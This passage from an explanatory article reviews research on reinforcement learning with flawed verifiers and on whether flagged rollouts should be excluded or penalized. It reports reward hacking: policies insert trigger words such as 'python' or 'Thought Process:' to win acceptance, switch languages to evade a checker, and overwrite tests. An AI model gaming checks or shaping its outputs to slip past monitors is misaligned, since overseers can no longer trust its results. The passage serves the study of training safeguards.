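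Several experiments in Gupta and Joshi's review are consistent with this. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, where the formula predicts only slower learning.

Errors that follow a pattern can do much more harm than random ones. In a controlled arithmetic task, a verifier accepted any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to include the word, and its true accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a correct verifier. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. In another study, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning, and 94% of the policy's outputs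 became the phrase "Thought Process:".

Wrongly rejecting good answers is usually less harmful, but it does reduce capability. In one study, average accuracy was 51.8% with a rule-based verifier that rejected some correct answers, and 54.5% when a small model overturned those rejections. A policy can also adapt to these errors. When a checker rejected answers in English, the policy switched to Chinese. Similarly, if a monitor keeps flagging a legitimate style, the policy could stop writing in that style, which would lower the monitor's false-positive rate.

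One experiment compared the two kinds of error at the same $J$ of 0.3. Accuracy on a coding task was 16.0% when most errors were wrongly rejected answers and 14.6% when most were wrongly accepted ones, compared with 20.8% without errors. This somewhat supports loose thresholds, which flag more good rollouts but miss fewer bad ones. The finding is consistent with the medical-chat result, in which screening out nearly half of the good answers lowered performance by only 1.2 points.

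An error rate measured before training may not hold during training. The verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger models. If it accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases, $J$ would fall from 0.58 to 0.07, and a policy trained with it would learn about an eighth as fast, even if the errors were random. The study compared different models rather than following one through training, so Gupta and Joshi treat a similar decline in reinforcement learning as a hypothesis for verifiers that do have reference answers.

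The evidence is also narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Only seven studies tested a defence against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning.

### The argument against excluding rollouts

Some practitioners think developers shouldn't drop unwanted rollouts at all. In *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, the blogger kalomaze argues that the reward should discourage unwanted behaviour, because dropping a rollout doesn't train the policy to avoid it. Deployed models don't have their outputs filtered this way, so users will see the behaviour that was dropped during training.

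kalomaze mainly criticizes an option in DAPO that masks answers cut off at the length limit. Harder problems tend to need longer reasoning, so the mask may disproportionately remove answers to those problems. kalomaze also objects that masked answers still count towards the group's average when DAPO calculates advantages. To illustrate, an invented group has one short correct answer with a reward of 1, plus one short wrong answer and two truncated answers, each with a reward of 0.

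| Rollout | Keep truncated answers as failures | Mask them after computing advantages | Remove them before computing advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, correct | +1.73 | +1.73 | +1.00 |
| Short, wrong | −0.58 | −0.58 | −1.00 |
| Each truncated answer | −0.58 | none | none |

Advantages in a group normally add up to zero. In the middle column they add up to +1.15, so the update reinforces the short answers overall, even though half of them are wrong. Removing the truncated answers first, as Wong and colleagues did with flagged rollouts, brings the sum back to zero but still doesn't discourage truncation.

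kalomaze cites Open-R1, Hugging Face's attempt to reproduce a reasoning model, as a practical example. Its developers found the mask essential for stability, but then rewards rose while test scores fell. They attributed this to the batch size being too small. kalomaze thinks their plots don't fully support that explanation and suspects the mask, but admits there are too many confounders to prove it. A run with the same settings and no mask would be much better evidence.

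Hacking took over in four runs despite Wong and colleagues' perfect labels. These runs support part of the argument, since screening did nothing to discourage overwriting the tests.

A wrong penalty does more harm than a wrong exclusion, as with the honest solution wrongly flagged in the tampering example. A truncated answer may be a sound solution that needed another hundred tokens. Gupta and Joshi describe penalties for truncated answers as reward noise, and cite evidence that masking these answers helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. A short limit probably cuts off more good solutions, so more of the penalties would be wrong.

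Whether to penalize flagged rollouts or exclude them therefore depends partly on the monitor's precision. If nine in ten flagged rollouts are bad, a penalty mostly discourages bad behavior, and exclusion discards that useful training signal. When bad rollouts are rare and most flags are false, a penalty mainly discourages good behavior. A batch-quantile rule flags a fixed share of every batch, so when a batch contains no bad rollouts, all the penalties fall on good ones.
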